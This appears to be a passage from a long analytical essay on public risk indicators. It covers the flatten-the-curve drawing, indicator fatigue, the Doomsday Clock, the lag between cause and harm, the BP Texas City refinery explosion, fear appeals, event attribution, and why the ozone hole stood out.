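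It follows that, in an epidemic that starts with very few cases, the share of people infected at the peak is 1 − (1 + ln R₀)/R₀, and the share ever infected, z, satisfies z = 1 − e^(−R₀z). The table applies these formulas to a hypothetical city of a million people with 700 intensive-care beds, where precautions cut R₀ from 2.5 to 1.5. It assumes that 1 in 100 infected people needs intensive care.

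| | Without precautions | With precautions throughout |
|---|---|---|
| R₀ | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| People infected at the peak | 233,000 | 63,000 |
| Intensive-care patients at the peak | 2,330 | 630 |
| Beds | 1,630 too few | 70 to spare |
| People ever infected | 893,000 | 583,000 |

The row for beds covers most of the drawing's lesson. The precautions that keep the city under Harris's line also prevent 310,000 infections, which was the CDC's third goal. Viewers of the shorter versions could easily conclude that everyone would eventually catch the virus and that staying at home only spread the cases out.

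The drawing also didn't show what happens if people stop taking precautions early. In the model, the hump comes down because the virus runs out of people to infect. If the city gives up its precautions when a tenth of its people have been infected, each case infects 2.5 × 0.9, or 2.25, others, and the epidemic takes off again. Boumans thinks the smooth, symmetrical hump encouraged the belief that COVID-19 was a wave that would subside by itself. Only a small part of the population had been infected when he wrote, so immunity couldn't explain why cases had fallen. They fell because people changed their behaviour and rose again when people changed it back, which produced a jagged line instead of a hump. His criticism applies better to the first year than to later ones, when infections and vaccines had given most people some immunity.

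Some governments aimed for fewer cases than the flattened curve showed, although the drawing made flattening look like the only alternative to disaster. On 14 March 2020, Wiles and Morris replaced their first drawing with another, *Stop the spread*. On 23 March, two weeks after the animation came out, New Zealand switched from trying to slow the virus to trying to eliminate it. By 9 June the country had recorded 1,154 confirmed cases and 22 deaths.

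### Did the drawing change what people did?

Li and Amanda Molder, a doctoral student, surveyed 500 American adults in July and August 2020 for *Can scientists use simple infographics to convince?* (2021). They asked people whether they had seen the chart, how effective they thought social distancing was, whether they thought the pandemic could be controlled, and whether they intended to keep their distance. Hamilton reports that 74% knew the chart. People who knew it were no more likely than the others to intend to keep their distance or to believe that precautions could control the pandemic.

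Li and Molder did find that, among people who had seen the chart, trust in scientists was less closely related to whether they thought the pandemic was controllable. The researchers think the chart may have given people enough knowledge to judge for themselves. But people who noticed and remembered a chart may already have been more inclined to make up their own minds, and a single survey can't separate the two explanations.

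The survey can't show what effect the chart had in March. By July nearly everyone had heard the argument for distancing from officials, employers and the news, so people who had never seen the chart probably knew its message. Many had also lived under orders to stay at home, and more than 70% of respondents were very likely to keep their distance anyway. Some people who said they hadn't seen the chart may have forgotten it. The sample was also too small to reliably detect a modest effect. With about 370 people who knew the chart and 130 who didn't, chance alone could produce a gap of a fifth of a standard deviation.

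Suppose the drawing persuaded many people to cancel a trip in the second week of March, and a week later their state told everyone to stay at home. By August, those who had acted early and those who had waited for the order would look the same in Li and Molder's data. To measure the early effect, researchers would have needed to show the drawing to a random half of a sample in early March and compare what the two halves did in the following days.

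Li herself warned against underestimating the chart because of this result, and cited its popularity as strong evidence that the message was important. People shared the hashtag #FlattenTheCurve more than a million times on Instagram. But this popularity shows that people liked the chart or agreed with it, not that it changed their behavior, since many may have decided to stay at home before they shared it. *The Day After* also had an enormous audience, and it did not change viewers' opinions on nuclear policy.

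### Readings without a remedy, and a remedy without readings

The Johns Hopkins dashboard mapped case counts for thousands of places, but people who saw the circle over their own city grow had to find out elsewhere what to do about it. The flatten-the-curve drawing gave them a reason to stay at home, but it did not show whether cases in their city were rising or falling.

The studies fit this division, though none was designed to test it. Maps didn't change people's intentions, and beliefs about case counts were almost unrelated to the precautions people took. The only evidence on whether the drawing changed behaviour is a survey that came too late. These results don't show that a picture with both current data and a remedy would have worked better. The obvious candidate is a graph of occupied hospital beds in one city, with a line for the number the city actually had, which would be Harris's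 drawing with data added. It would also need an honest estimate of how many beds hospitals could add in an emergency, and the line would move as they added them.

Such a graph would still leave out the tall hump, because an epidemic that people have prevented produces no data. New Zealand's daily cases peaked at 89 on 5 April 2020, which could make a strict lockdown seem excessive. On 28 April Wiles and Morris adapted a graph by the country's COVID-19 modellers to explain what the lockdown had achieved, and called it *When success looks like an over-reaction*.

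## Why do rising numbers stop alarming people?

New Zealand's daily COVID-19 cases soon fell to almost zero, but people elsewhere watched totals climb for years, and atmospheric carbon dioxide has been rising for much longer. *Indicator fatigue* is the weakening of people's response to a number that keeps rising or that they keep hearing. Commentators often confuse at least four explanations for it. These are easiest to tell apart by imagining the readers of a newspaper that prints a death toll every day.

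| Mechanism | What happens | In the newspaper example |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | A repeated message provokes a weaker reaction | The hundredth report upsets a reader less than the first, even if the number is the same |
| Insensitivity to scale | Feeling doesn't grow in proportion to the number | Someone who sees a single report reacts to 20,000 deaths much as they would to 10,000 |
| Shifting baseline | People revise their idea of what is normal | After a year of 1,000 deaths a day, 1,000 deaths a day is ordinary |
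| Competition for attention | Another subject takes up people's time | The reader turns to the pages about a war |

### Habituation

Stevens, Oh and Taylor (2021), in *Desensitization to Fear-Inducing COVID-19 Health News on Twitter*, sampled 1,465 tweets from January to early December 2020 that linked to news stories about COVID-19 in the United States. They used a program to calculate the percentage of words in each story and tweet that expressed anxiety, such as "risk" or "worried", and compared the results with the national death toll on the day of the tweet.

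Each extra percentage point of anxious words in a news story multiplied by 2.65 the odds that a tweet sharing it contained any anxious words. Once the COVID death toll had passed about 133,000, the odds of a tweet containing anxious words were less than half what they had been when the toll was below about 22,000. The stories also contained a smaller share of anxious words. Stevens and colleagues conclude that the news had lost its ability to frighten readers.

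Their results support only part of this. If readers had habituated, an anxious story should have affected them less later in the year. But the estimated multiplier was higher in the two highest bands of deaths (about 3.5 and 5.0) than in the lowest (2.65), and these differences were not statistically significant. Among tweets that did contain anxious words, the link with the story's anxiety weakened as deaths rose, but that change was not significant either.

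The death toll is also an awkward measure because it is cumulative. It never falls, so comparing high tolls with low ones means comparing later months with earlier ones. A rate, such as deaths per day, better reflects the current danger. Johnson and colleagues surveyed the same panel six times, so the responses can be roughly compared with both measures. The daily figures in the table are the rise in the toll between surveys divided by the number of days.

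| Survey | US deaths so far | Average deaths a day since the last survey | Personal risk (1–6) | Dread (1–6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | almost none | n/a | 2.57 | 2.64 |
| April–May 2020 | 55,000 | 930 | 3.26 | 3.16 |
| August 2020 | 156,000 | 1,010 | 3.47 | 3.25 |
| October 2020 | 212,000 | 820 | 3.39 | 3.17 |
| January–February 2021 | 409,000 | 1,930 | 3.61 | 3.25 |
| March–April 2021 | 541,000 | 2,160 | 3.27 | 3.09 |

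Between the second survey and the fifth, the death toll rose more than sevenfold and dread hardly changed. If people had habituated, dread should have fallen, but it hadn't after nine months of daily reports. The sense of personal risk dipped in October, after the slowest stretch of deaths, and peaked in the winter. It fell in the spring, when Americans had received more than 100 million vaccinations. These changes are small, and many participants had dropped out by then, but they look more like people loosely tracking the danger than going numb.

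Habituation is clearer in two older studies that Johnson and colleagues cite. One followed the neighbours of a new waste incinerator for five years, and those who lived closest came to see it as less risky. In the other, people in French Guiana came to feel less at risk from an epidemic of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease, before cases had begun to fall. The incinerator's neighbours may have learned from five uneventful years, but that explanation doesn't fit the epidemic.

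### Insensitivity to scale

The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues argue that people's feelings respond far more to images than to quantities. In *psychophysical numbing*, the milder form of this effect, each further death adds less concern than the one before. If concern grew as the square root of the death toll, the first 10,000 deaths would add 100 units of concern (√10,000), and another 10,000 on top of 100,000 would add only about 15 (√110,000 − √100,000). In the stronger form, *compassion fade*, total concern falls as the number of victims grows.

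Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014), in *Compassion Fade*, tested whether compassion falls as the number of people in need rises. Their sample was 208 Swedish students, who read about a hungry seven-year-old girl, a nine-year-old boy, or both. On average, they were willing to give 37.7 kronor to one child and 26.3 to the two together. The gap was smaller in a second group, who could give real money from 70 kronor they had just earned. They gave 24.5 kronor to one child and 21.5 to two, a difference significant only in a one-tailed test, though the researchers had predicted its direction. Students also felt better about giving to one child, and this difference in feeling statistically accounted for the difference in donations.

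Not every study finds the effect. The experiments in *The elusive power of the individual victim* showed no difference between charity appeals about one victim and appeals about many. And a choice between one child and two is very different from a national death toll. *Negative Perception of the COVID-19 Pandemic Is Dropping* cites a closer comparison, an analysis of news and social media in which fear and anger were more common in texts that mentioned fewer deaths. But a story about one death is often about a murder or an accident, with details that would frighten readers regardless of how many people died.

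Famous cases usually mix several mechanisms. In September 2015 newspapers printed photographs of Alan Kurdi, a three-year-old Syrian refugee who had drowned in the Mediterranean. Daily donations to a Swedish Red Cross fund for Syrian refugees rose 55-fold, according to *Brain imaging evidence for why we are numbed by numbers*. When 700 refugees drowned in May 2016, news coverage was much thinner. The difference fits compassion fade, but it also fits habituation, because readers had by then had eight more months of such news.

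Dread stayed nearly constant in Johnson's panel, as psychophysical numbing predicts. One would expect the same result if people paid attention to daily deaths, which only doubled, and the survey data aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

### Shifting baselines

Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, measured how quickly people get used to unusual weather. They collected 2.18 billion tweets sent from the mainland United States between March 2014 and November 2016 and counted those about the weather in each county and week. They compared these counts with how far the temperature differed from the 1981–1990 average for that place and time of year.

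People tweeted more about the weather when it was unusual. But in counties where the same unusual cold had recurred for more than five years in a row, people no longer tweeted more about it. The effect faded even faster for unusual heat, though that estimate is less precise. Moore and colleagues infer that people judge the weather against what they experienced between two and eight years ago, and give most weight to the last two to four years of that window.

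Their model of "normal" for a given year is a weighted average of past temperatures:

normal(*y*) = w₂T(*y* − 2) + w₃T(*y* − 3) + … + w₈T(*y* − 8)

Here T is the temperature in a given year and the weights *w* add up to 1. Suppose a country warms steadily by 0.05°C a year and, for simplicity, the weights are equal. "Normal" is then the temperature of five years ago, so every year feels 0.25°C too warm. The gap is the same in 2030 and 2090, although 2090 is 3°C hotter. When Moore and colleagues applied their estimated weights to climate projections with very high emissions, about a quarter of the years this century came out cooler than people would expect.

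To find out whether unusual temperatures still bothered people who had stopped remarking on them, the team measured the mood of tweets that didn't mention the weather. Unusual heat and cold still made these tweets more negative after five to ten years of exposure.

Tweeting about the weather is not the same as judging a risk. The tweets cover less than three years, so the five-year estimate comes from comparing places with different histories. The result for heat was much weaker when the team included dry areas. Moore and colleagues think storms, floods and fires may be harder to get used to than average temperatures.

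A graph can correct a shifting baseline because it still shows the old one. The Keeling curve, for example, starts at 313 ppm. News stories about round numbers lack this advantage, and the round numbers now come faster. Carbon dioxide took nearly twelve years to rise by 10 ppm at the pace of the 1960s, and takes under four at the pace of 2020–2025. If readers get used to milestones as they get used to weather, which is a guess, each one now arrives while the last still seems recent. Counting news stories about 400, 410, 420 and 430 ppm would be a simple way to check whether interest is shrinking.

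### Competition for attention

The "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, associated with the psychologist Elke Weber, holds that people can only worry so much, so concern about a new threat reduces concern about an old one. The pandemic was a natural test of whether concern about climate change would fall.

Climate change lost public attention when the COVID-19 pandemic began. Spisak, State and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, analysed every link that Americans shared on Facebook from August 2019 to December 2020. Before late March 2020, a median of 0.25% of each day's links mentioned climate change or global warming. Over the next four and a half months, the median was 0.05%. The absolute number of climate links also fell, so the drop wasn't only due to extra posts about the virus. Sharing recovered briefly that autumn during record wildfires,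 especially in the western states.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, worry about climate change held up much better than attention to it. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. On three of four measures, people thought climate change was as serious as before. On the fourth, the danger to themselves and their families, the average fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. While Britain was still under fairly strict lockdown, 55% chose climate change as the bigger threat to the world's future and 33% chose COVID-19. Yet the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" had more than halved. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, found the same pattern in the United States, Italy and China, and suggest that people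 have a finite pool of attention rather than of worry.

These studies have gaps. Evensen and colleagues asked people how serious climate change was, which is not quite the same as asking how worried they were. School climate strikes and the Australian bushfires also took place between their surveys and could have offset some loss of concern. Other research has had mixed results. In *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025) list studies that found concern fell slightly in Norway and rose in several other European countries during the pandemic, and fell in Britain and the United States during the recession after 2008. In their own survey of Ukrainians in autumn 2023, 52% said the war had changed their lives completely, and 49% were still worried about extreme weather linked to climate change. They had no pre-war figure for comparison.

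The way a survey question is asked can also create displacement. Before an election in which climate was prominent, 35% of Finns named the environment among the country's two most important issues. That share was 24% in the first wave of COVID-19 and 15% ten months into the Russian invasion of Ukraine, according to figures in *How is political trust associated with economic and environmental policy prioritization?* The pollsters changed the wording between surveys, but the bigger problem is that respondents could name only two issues. A Finn who worried about the climate as much as before would have left it out if war and inflation seemed more urgent.

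The pandemic made people pay less attention to climate change, but their sense of its risk stayed mostly the same. The drop in attention could still affect policy if governments act mainly when the public is paying attention.

### When is less alarm reasonable?

People who stop worrying about a rising number may be making a mistake, or they may have noticed that it no longer indicates the same danger. A person's risk from a disease is the chance of catching it multiplied by the chance of serious harm once infected. Suppose someone at first has a 1% chance of infection in a month and 1% of infections are fatal, so their monthly risk of death is 1 in 10,000. If infections then triple, but vaccines and immunity from past infections cut the chance of death once infected to 0.1%, the monthly risk falls by 70%, to 3 in 100,000.

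Vaccines and earlier infections made COVID-19 less dangerous per infection, so people may have been right to find the same case count less alarming in 2022 than in 2020. Vaccines can't justify the calmer tweets in Stevens's sample, which ends twelve days before the first American vaccination. Fear can also fall because the threat has receded. *The Effect of Coronavirus Exposure on CEO Perceptions of Climate Change* found that average fear of the virus among people surveyed in China dropped from 2.70 to 2.40 on a five-point scale once the country had its outbreak under control.

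That excuse doesn't apply to climate change, because 430 ppm of carbon dioxide traps just as much heat when people are used to it. The tweets Moore studied are the best evidence here that getting used to a change can be a mistake, since the weather kept making people unhappy after they stopped mentioning it. But some numbness is useful. Stevens and colleagues point out that constant fear can paralyse people who still have to get through the day.

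### The Doomsday Clock runs out of room

When an indicator has a fixed end, its settings can end up much closer together, as the Doomsday Clock's recent ones have. The Bulletin's board can move the hands back, and at the end of the Cold War they stood at 17 minutes to midnight, according to Associated Press' *'Doomsday Clock' moves closer to midnight* (2026).

| Setting | Seconds to midnight | Change |
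|---|---|---|
| End of the Cold War | 1,020 | n/a |
| 2023 | 90 | n/a |
| 2024 | 90 | none |
| 2025 | 89 | 1 second |
| 2026 | 85 | 4 seconds |

The board can't set the Doomsday Clock to midnight while there is still anyone to warn, but at four seconds a year the hands would get there in 2048. To keep announcing that things are worse, the board has to take ever smaller steps, and in recent years it has switched from minutes to seconds. The move from 89 to 85 seconds used up 4.5% of the remaining distance. The same proportion would have been 46 seconds when the clock stood at 17 minutes. Nobody can say what danger one second represents, and most people would probably react to 85 seconds exactly as they did to 90.

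The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' board set the Doomsday Clock closer to midnight than ever before in 2023, 2025 and 2026, and "closest ever" was the headline each time. In 2024 it left the clock unchanged, and The Verge quoted the Bulletin's warning that 90 seconds "must not engender complacency". The Bulletin's 2026 statement includes no figures on whether the public had noticed the previous setting.

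The Clock now also covers dangers other than nuclear war. The 2026 statement still begins with nuclear weapons, including the approaching end of New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals. It then covers record temperatures, laboratory-made "mirror" bacteria that could evade natural controls, artificial intelligence, disinformation and the spread of autocracy. Adding dangers should move the Clock closer to midnight even if none of them has grown, so 85 seconds is hard to compare with the 17 minutes of the early 1990s. Combining dangers also hides progress, because the hands might not move at all if two governments agreed to cut their warheads in a year of record heat.

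### What people have tried against fatigue

One remedy is to report a number only when it crosses a threshold or sets a record. The closest thing to a test is *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions*, which compares 1,605 people's views of the weather in 2022 with the record hot days where they lived. Each record day raised their rating of how excessive the heat had been by about 0.008 points on a five-point scale, and record days had no detectable effect on belief in climate change. But these people lived through the heat, and reading about a record may affect people differently.

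There is better evidence for changing the unit, at least in the short run. Västfjäll and colleagues reversed the fading of compassion by describing several children as a single group. Charts showing whether a lake froze made a warming trend seem more serious than charts of its town's temperature. Both studies measured the response to a new format, whereas fatigue develops with repeated viewing. People would presumably get used to a lake that never freezes, too. The effect of the Bulletin's change from minutes to seconds has had years to wear off, so that change would be a more useful case if someone had polled people before and after.

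A publisher can also retire a series. Johns Hopkins closed its COVID dashboard only because its data sources were disappearing, so the closure is little help in judging whether a pause in publication would restore attention.

Spisak and colleagues recommend presenting climate change, pandemics and other crises as parts of one problem, so that they stop competing. But in an experiment by Genschel and colleagues, summarised by Błaszczyk and Dyczek, Europeans who read a message that mentioned COVID-19 or Russian aggression supported climate policies less than those who read about the climate alone.

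## Should an indicator show the cause or the harm?

Changing an indicator's unit or announcing it less often doesn't help much if it measures the wrong thing. An indicator can measure a cause, such as carbon dioxide in the air, a harm, such as deaths, or something in between. People find it easier to care about a measure close to the harm, but it gives them less warning. How much the lost warning matters depends on how fast the risk is growing.

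### What an 18-day delay hides

Suppose that new infections double every three days, and that people who die of the disease do so 18 days after catching it. Infections double six times in 18 days, so today's deaths reflect an epidemic 1/64 the size of the present one. If one infection in 100 is fatal and 100 people died today, then 10,000 people caught the disease 18 days ago and 640,000 caught it today. Even if nobody caught it after today, deaths would still climb to 6,400 a day.

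If an indicator lags infections by L days and the epidemic doubles every T days, the epidemic has grown by a factor of 2^(L/T) since the infections that the indicator reflects. The table compares deaths with a hypothetical indicator that lags infections by only six days, as a count of positive tests might.

| Infections double every | Growth hidden by deaths (18-day lag) | Growth hidden by a six-day lag | Share of deaths from infections so far that are still to come |
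|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 64 times | 4 times | 98% |
| 9 days | 4 times | 1.6 times | 75% |
| 18 days | 2 times | 1.3 times | 50% |

The faster indicator gives 12 days' extra notice in every row, but those days matter much more when the epidemic grows quickly. A government facing the slowest of these epidemics might reasonably wait for deaths to rise, since deaths are harder to miscount than cases. In the fastest epidemic, by the time the death count looked serious, nearly all the people who would die of existing infections would still be alive, and a lockdown could not save them.

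The delay also makes it harder to see that precautions are working. If infections start to halve every nine days, deaths will soon reflect an epidemic four times larger than the current one. For the first two weeks or so, deaths may keep rising, and people staying at home could conclude that it isn't helping.

For slow risks too, the lag between cause and harm matters relative to how fast the cause grows. The air held about 277 parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide in 1750. The excess over that level was 36 ppm when Keeling began measuring in 1958 and is about 151 ppm now, so it has doubled roughly every 33 years. A harm that trailed the gas by 33 years would lag one doubling behind, as deaths do when they trail by 18 days in an epidemic that doubles every 18 days. Air temperature responds in less than 33 years, but ice sheets and sea level take much longer.

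### A refinery with its best injury rate ever

A death count eventually shows how dangerous an epidemic is. But a count of common harms can look good for years while the danger grows, if the harm that matters most is rare.

On 23 March 2005, explosions and fires at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. According to the US Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), operators restarting a unit pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for over three hours without letting any out. Shortly before the explosion, the liquid had reached 158 feet, but the control system showed 7.9 feet. The tower overflowed, a cloud of vapour formed, and an idling pickup truck probably set it alight.

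BP's managers judged safety at the Texas City refinery mainly by its injury rate, the number of recordable injuries a year for every 100 full-time workers. BP counted a death the same as any other injury. In July 2004 the refinery reported a "best ever" rate to a visiting senior executive. Yet hazardous material had leaked from its equipment 399 times in 2002, and it leaked 607 times in 2004. If the leaks were independent of one another, chance would typically move a count of 399 by about 20 either way, so it was very unlikely to explain a rise of 208. BP recorded the leaks but did not manage the refinery by them. Its executives considered intervening further at the refinery but decided against it because the injury rate had improved.

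A refinery can reduce slips, falls and vehicle accidents while neglecting the risk of explosions, because explosions have different causes. Explosions are also too rare for a count of them to be a good measure of that risk. Suppose a well-run refinery has a 1% chance of a major explosion each year and a badly run one has a 10% chance. The well-run refinery has a 95% chance of going five years without an explosion, and the badly run one has a 59% chance. Five years without an explosion is therefore only weak evidence that a refinery is well run.

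At the Chemical Safety Board's urging, BP set up the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker Panel and chaired by former Secretary of State James Baker. The panel reviewed all five of BP's American refineries, but under its charter it was not to duplicate the search for the accident's cause. It concluded that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for a sign that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions, which "created a false sense of confidence". The panel added that other companies also used injury rates this way.

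### Leading and lagging indicators

The panel recommended that BP monitor its refineries with both leading and lagging indicators. In safety engineering, a *lagging indicator* measures failures that have already happened, such as injuries or leaks. A *leading indicator* measures something that engineers believe comes before a failure, such as the percentage of equipment overdue for inspection.

The terms "leading" and "lagging" only partly match the distinction between indicators that show causes and those that show harm. The panel lists leaks as lagging because a leak means that a safeguard has already failed. But leaks at Texas City rose for two years before the explosion, so they could have served as an early warning. Whether an indicator leads or lags depends on which event people want to prevent.

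Leading indicators have their own weaknesses. The panel notes that equipment can fail even when its inspections are up to date. Many of these indicators also count completed tasks, and people can record a task as done without doing it. At Texas City, staff ticked off critical steps in the startup procedure they had not carried out. Incentives can also affect these indicators. The share of safety actions that the refinery closed on time fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004, and the manager responsible said it had fallen since BP stopped using it to calculate bonuses. The figure could have been a useful warning, but while it affected bonuses, staff had a reason to make it look good.

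Better indicators might not have prevented the Texas City refinery explosion. The refinery's business plan of 15 March 2005, eight days before the explosion, included a warning that the site would probably kill someone within 12 to 18 months. BP had cut budgets despite clear warnings about worn-out equipment. Twenty years later, the Chemical Safety Board included the development and tracking of safety indicators among the industry's advances, according to Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board marks 20th anniversary of Texas City refinery explosion* (2025). That suggests companies now measure more of the right things, but it doesn't show that they act on the results.

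### Do frightening pictures of harm move people?

A refinery's list of overdue inspections is unlikely to frighten the public. Campaigners who want attention often show the harm instead, hoping that fear will make a distant problem more salient. McQueen (2018) notes in *Wages of Fear* that critics have called this approach scaremongering, undemocratic and counterproductive.

The best-known evidence on climate change against showing the harm comes from two studies of how people respond to pictures and symbols of it. *Fear Won't Do It* (O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole, 2009) reports that frightening images attracted attention well, but fear was generally ineffective at getting people personally engaged. The most engaging images were unthreatening and connected with people's everyday emotions and concerns. The 1983 television film *The Day After* had a similar effect. Its audience thought more about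 nuclear war but, in one survey, felt less able to do anything about it.

Research on frightening messages in general is more encouraging. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples, totalling 27,372 people, from studies that compared a frightening message with a milder one or none. The frightening messages raised a combined measure of attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random person who received the frightening message would score higher than a random person from the comparison group about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the message had no effect. The researchers found no circumstances in which fear backfired.

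The effect was larger when the message assured people that they could take the recommended action or that it would work. It was also larger for one-time actions, such as getting vaccinated, than for repeated ones, such as exercising. Messages that stressed people's own chances of harm changed intentions and behaviour, even when they made the harm sound manageable.

These findings explain part of the disagreement. A fear appeal, as Tannenbaum and colleagues define it, warns people what will happen if they don't follow its advice. A photograph of a flooded town gives no advice, and most actions that would reduce climate change have to be repeated for years by millions of people. On this evidence, a frightening climate picture without a remedy should have a weak effect rather than a harmful one. But Tannenbaum and colleagues mention an earlier review that found fear appeals had no effect and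 another, from 2013, that found a negative effect. Only 71 of the 248 studies they analysed measured whether people were afraid, so the role of fear in the rest is an assumption.

It is also unclear whether an indicator should show harm to the viewer or to other people. Spence and Pidgeon found that people asked to think about the social effects of climate change had more positive attitudes towards cutting emissions than people asked to think about the personal effects. Personal danger may work best when people can protect themselves, as with sunscreen or a vaccine. Nobody can protect themselves from climate change by cutting only their own emissions, so concern for other people may be a better reason to support cuts.

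### Connecting a harm to its cause

Pictures of harm are also poor at showing its cause. O'Neill (2017) points out in *Engaging with climate change imagery* that text can state a cause precisely, whereas an image can only imply one. A photograph of a burnt street looks the same whether or not carbon dioxide contributed to the fire.

Climate scientists use *event attribution* to link human-caused warming to particular weather events. They first define the event, for example as a day at least as hot as the one that made the news. They then use weather records and climate models to estimate the probability of such an event in today's climate (p₁) and in a climate without that warming (p₀). The *probability ratio* is p₁/p₀.

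Suppose a town's hottest day of the year varies around its average in a bell curve, and warming has raised the average by half a standard deviation. A day at least two standard deviations above the old average used to have a 2.3% chance each year. That threshold is now only 1.5 standard deviations above the average, so the chance is 6.7%, a probability ratio of 2.9. For a threshold three standard deviations above the old average, the chance rises from 0.13% to 0.62%, a ratio of 4.6. The same warming therefore gives different headline figures, depending on how researchers define the event. The size of the ozone hole similarly depends on the 220-unit threshold.

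In January 2025 fires in and around Los Angeles killed about 30 people. About three weeks after they began, World Weather Attribution, an international network of researchers, estimated that weather as conducive to fire as this now occurs there about once every 17 years, and that warming had made it about 35% more likely. The figures convert as follows:

p₁ = 1/17 ≈ 5.9% a year

p₀ = 5.9% / 1.35 ≈ 4.4% a year, or once every 23 years

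share of such events due to warming = 1 − 1/1.35 ≈ 26%

Over a long period, about a quarter of such spells of weather would not have occurred without the warming, but the calculation can't show whether this one would have. It covers only the weather, and the deaths also depended on what started the fires, where people had built houses, and how quickly they could leave, so it would be wrong to blame warming for 26% of them. Event attribution is a more honest way to link harm to its cause, but it may not be more persuasive, because a ratio of 1.35 is less dramatic than the pictures of burning houses beside it in the news.

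Attribution cannot recover lost lead time either, because the harm has to happen before anyone can attribute it. It is useful because it gives people a reason to care now about a cause that will do more harm later.

### Between the chlorine and the cancer

Indicators that show the cause work better when a risk grows quickly relative to the delay before harm appears, when the harm is irreversible, or when the disaster is too rare to count. But they depend on a stable link between cause and harm. After vaccination, the same number of COVID-19 cases led to fewer deaths, and a government that watched only cases would have overreacted. Indicators that show the harm are better for checking whether that link still holds and whether a remedy has saved anyone.

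An indicator that falls between the cause and the harm can be better for the public than either, as with the ozone hole. Stratospheric chlorine measures the cause directly, but it is hard to picture. Skin cancer is the harm people feared, but it usually appears years or decades after exposure, and cases can also rise because people sunbathe more or live longer. By 1985, ozone readings at Halley Bay had already fallen by a third, while cancer counts could not yet have shown any effect of the hole. The readings came early enough to limit the harm. On a map, the ozone loss also looked like damage, and people only had to know that thinner ozone means stronger sunlight to connect it with their own skin.

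The size of the ozone hole depends on each year's weather as well as on chlorine, which makes it less useful for judging the Montreal Protocol. Scientists who want to know whether countries are keeping to the treaty measure the ozone-depleting chemicals themselves.

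## Which properties of the ozone hole do the other indicators share?

The ozone readings came between the cause and the harm, but the ozone hole was unusual in other ways too. The table compares it with six other indicators on seven properties drawn from its history. Whether a remedy is available depends on the risk, not the indicator, so indicators of the same risk get the same mark in the remedy column.

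| Indicator | Single picture | Sharp change | Personal harm | Named cause | Available remedy | Trusted measurement | Visible response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone hole | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Keeling curve | Yes | No | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
| Hockey stick | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Warming stripes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
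| Mushroom cloud | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| COVID-19 dashboards | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Flatten-the-curve drawing | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No |

Some of these marks are debatable. The ozone hole gets only "partly" for visible response because it reached its record size in 2006, nineteen years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol (EARTH Magazine, *Benchmarks*). Dashboards get a higher mark because New Zealand's daily COVID-19 cases dropped almost to zero soon after its lockdown. The mushroom cloud and the flatten-the-curve drawing contain no data, so they get "no" for both visible response and trusted measurement.

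To count as a single picture, an indicator has to show the current state of the risk. The mushroom cloud and the drawing can't do this, and the Johns Hopkins map did it only in part. The cloud's "yes" for sharp change is generous, because an explosion is a sudden change in the harm, while the risk of war may have been building for years. The warming stripes get "partly" for personal harm because people can download a version for their own country, but the stripes show temperature rather than injuries.

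Nuclear weapons have identifiable makers and owners, while a virus spreads through ordinary contact and nearly everyone burns fossil fuels. The remedies for the other risks are also harder than giving up spray cans. Staying at home reduced COVID-19 infections, but few people could afford to do it for a year. Governments can cut their arsenals, but one that does so alone may feel less safe. Wind and solar power replace some fossil fuels, though not yet in most steelmaking or aviation.

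### What the famous indicators have in common

Every indicator in the table has, at least in part, a single picture and a cause that people can name. The picture is unsurprising, since the comparison started from famous pictures. No other property is necessary for fame, except perhaps some kind of remedy. The Keeling curve became famous without a sharp change or visible harm to people, and the cloud and the drawing became famous without a measurement.

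The ozone hole has six of the seven properties, and no other indicator has more than two. But the list was based on the ozone hole, which was therefore bound to score well. A list based on the Keeling curve would probably include a continuous record from one site and a graph named after a scientist, and the ozone hole would score lower on it.

### Did the remedy set ozone apart?

One proposal is that the ozone hole differed from the other indicators because a remedy was available and the hole responded visibly to action. Both properties depend on the risk as much as on the picture. The claim about visible response is wrong, because COVID-19 dashboards responded faster than the ozone hole, whose recovery came too late to explain the 1987 treaty.

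The half about the remedy has more support. Grundmann (2018), in *Ozone and climate governance*, notes that five companies in four countries dominated the world's CFC production and that cheap substitutes were becoming available. He calls ozone depletion a "tame" problem, which has an identifiable solution, and climate change a "wicked" one, for which people disagree even about what would count as success. He lists twelve proposed responses to climate change, from nuclear power to abolishing capitalism, and notes that many contradict each other. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) draws the lesson that the best way to end greenhouse gas emissions is to develop reliable and profitable substitutes.

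Reagan administration documents show how officials weighed the cost of cutting CFCs. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) describes a cabinet split in 1987. The State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency wanted to cut CFCs by half, while a group around Interior Secretary Donald Hodel opposed cutting them by more than 20%. In May the president's Council of Economic Advisers, which had been sceptical of regulation, estimated that a freeze followed by a 20% cut would prevent about 992,900 American deaths and bring benefits about 100 times the costs. It estimated that a further 30% cut would save another 78,700 lives, and this also seemed worth the cost.

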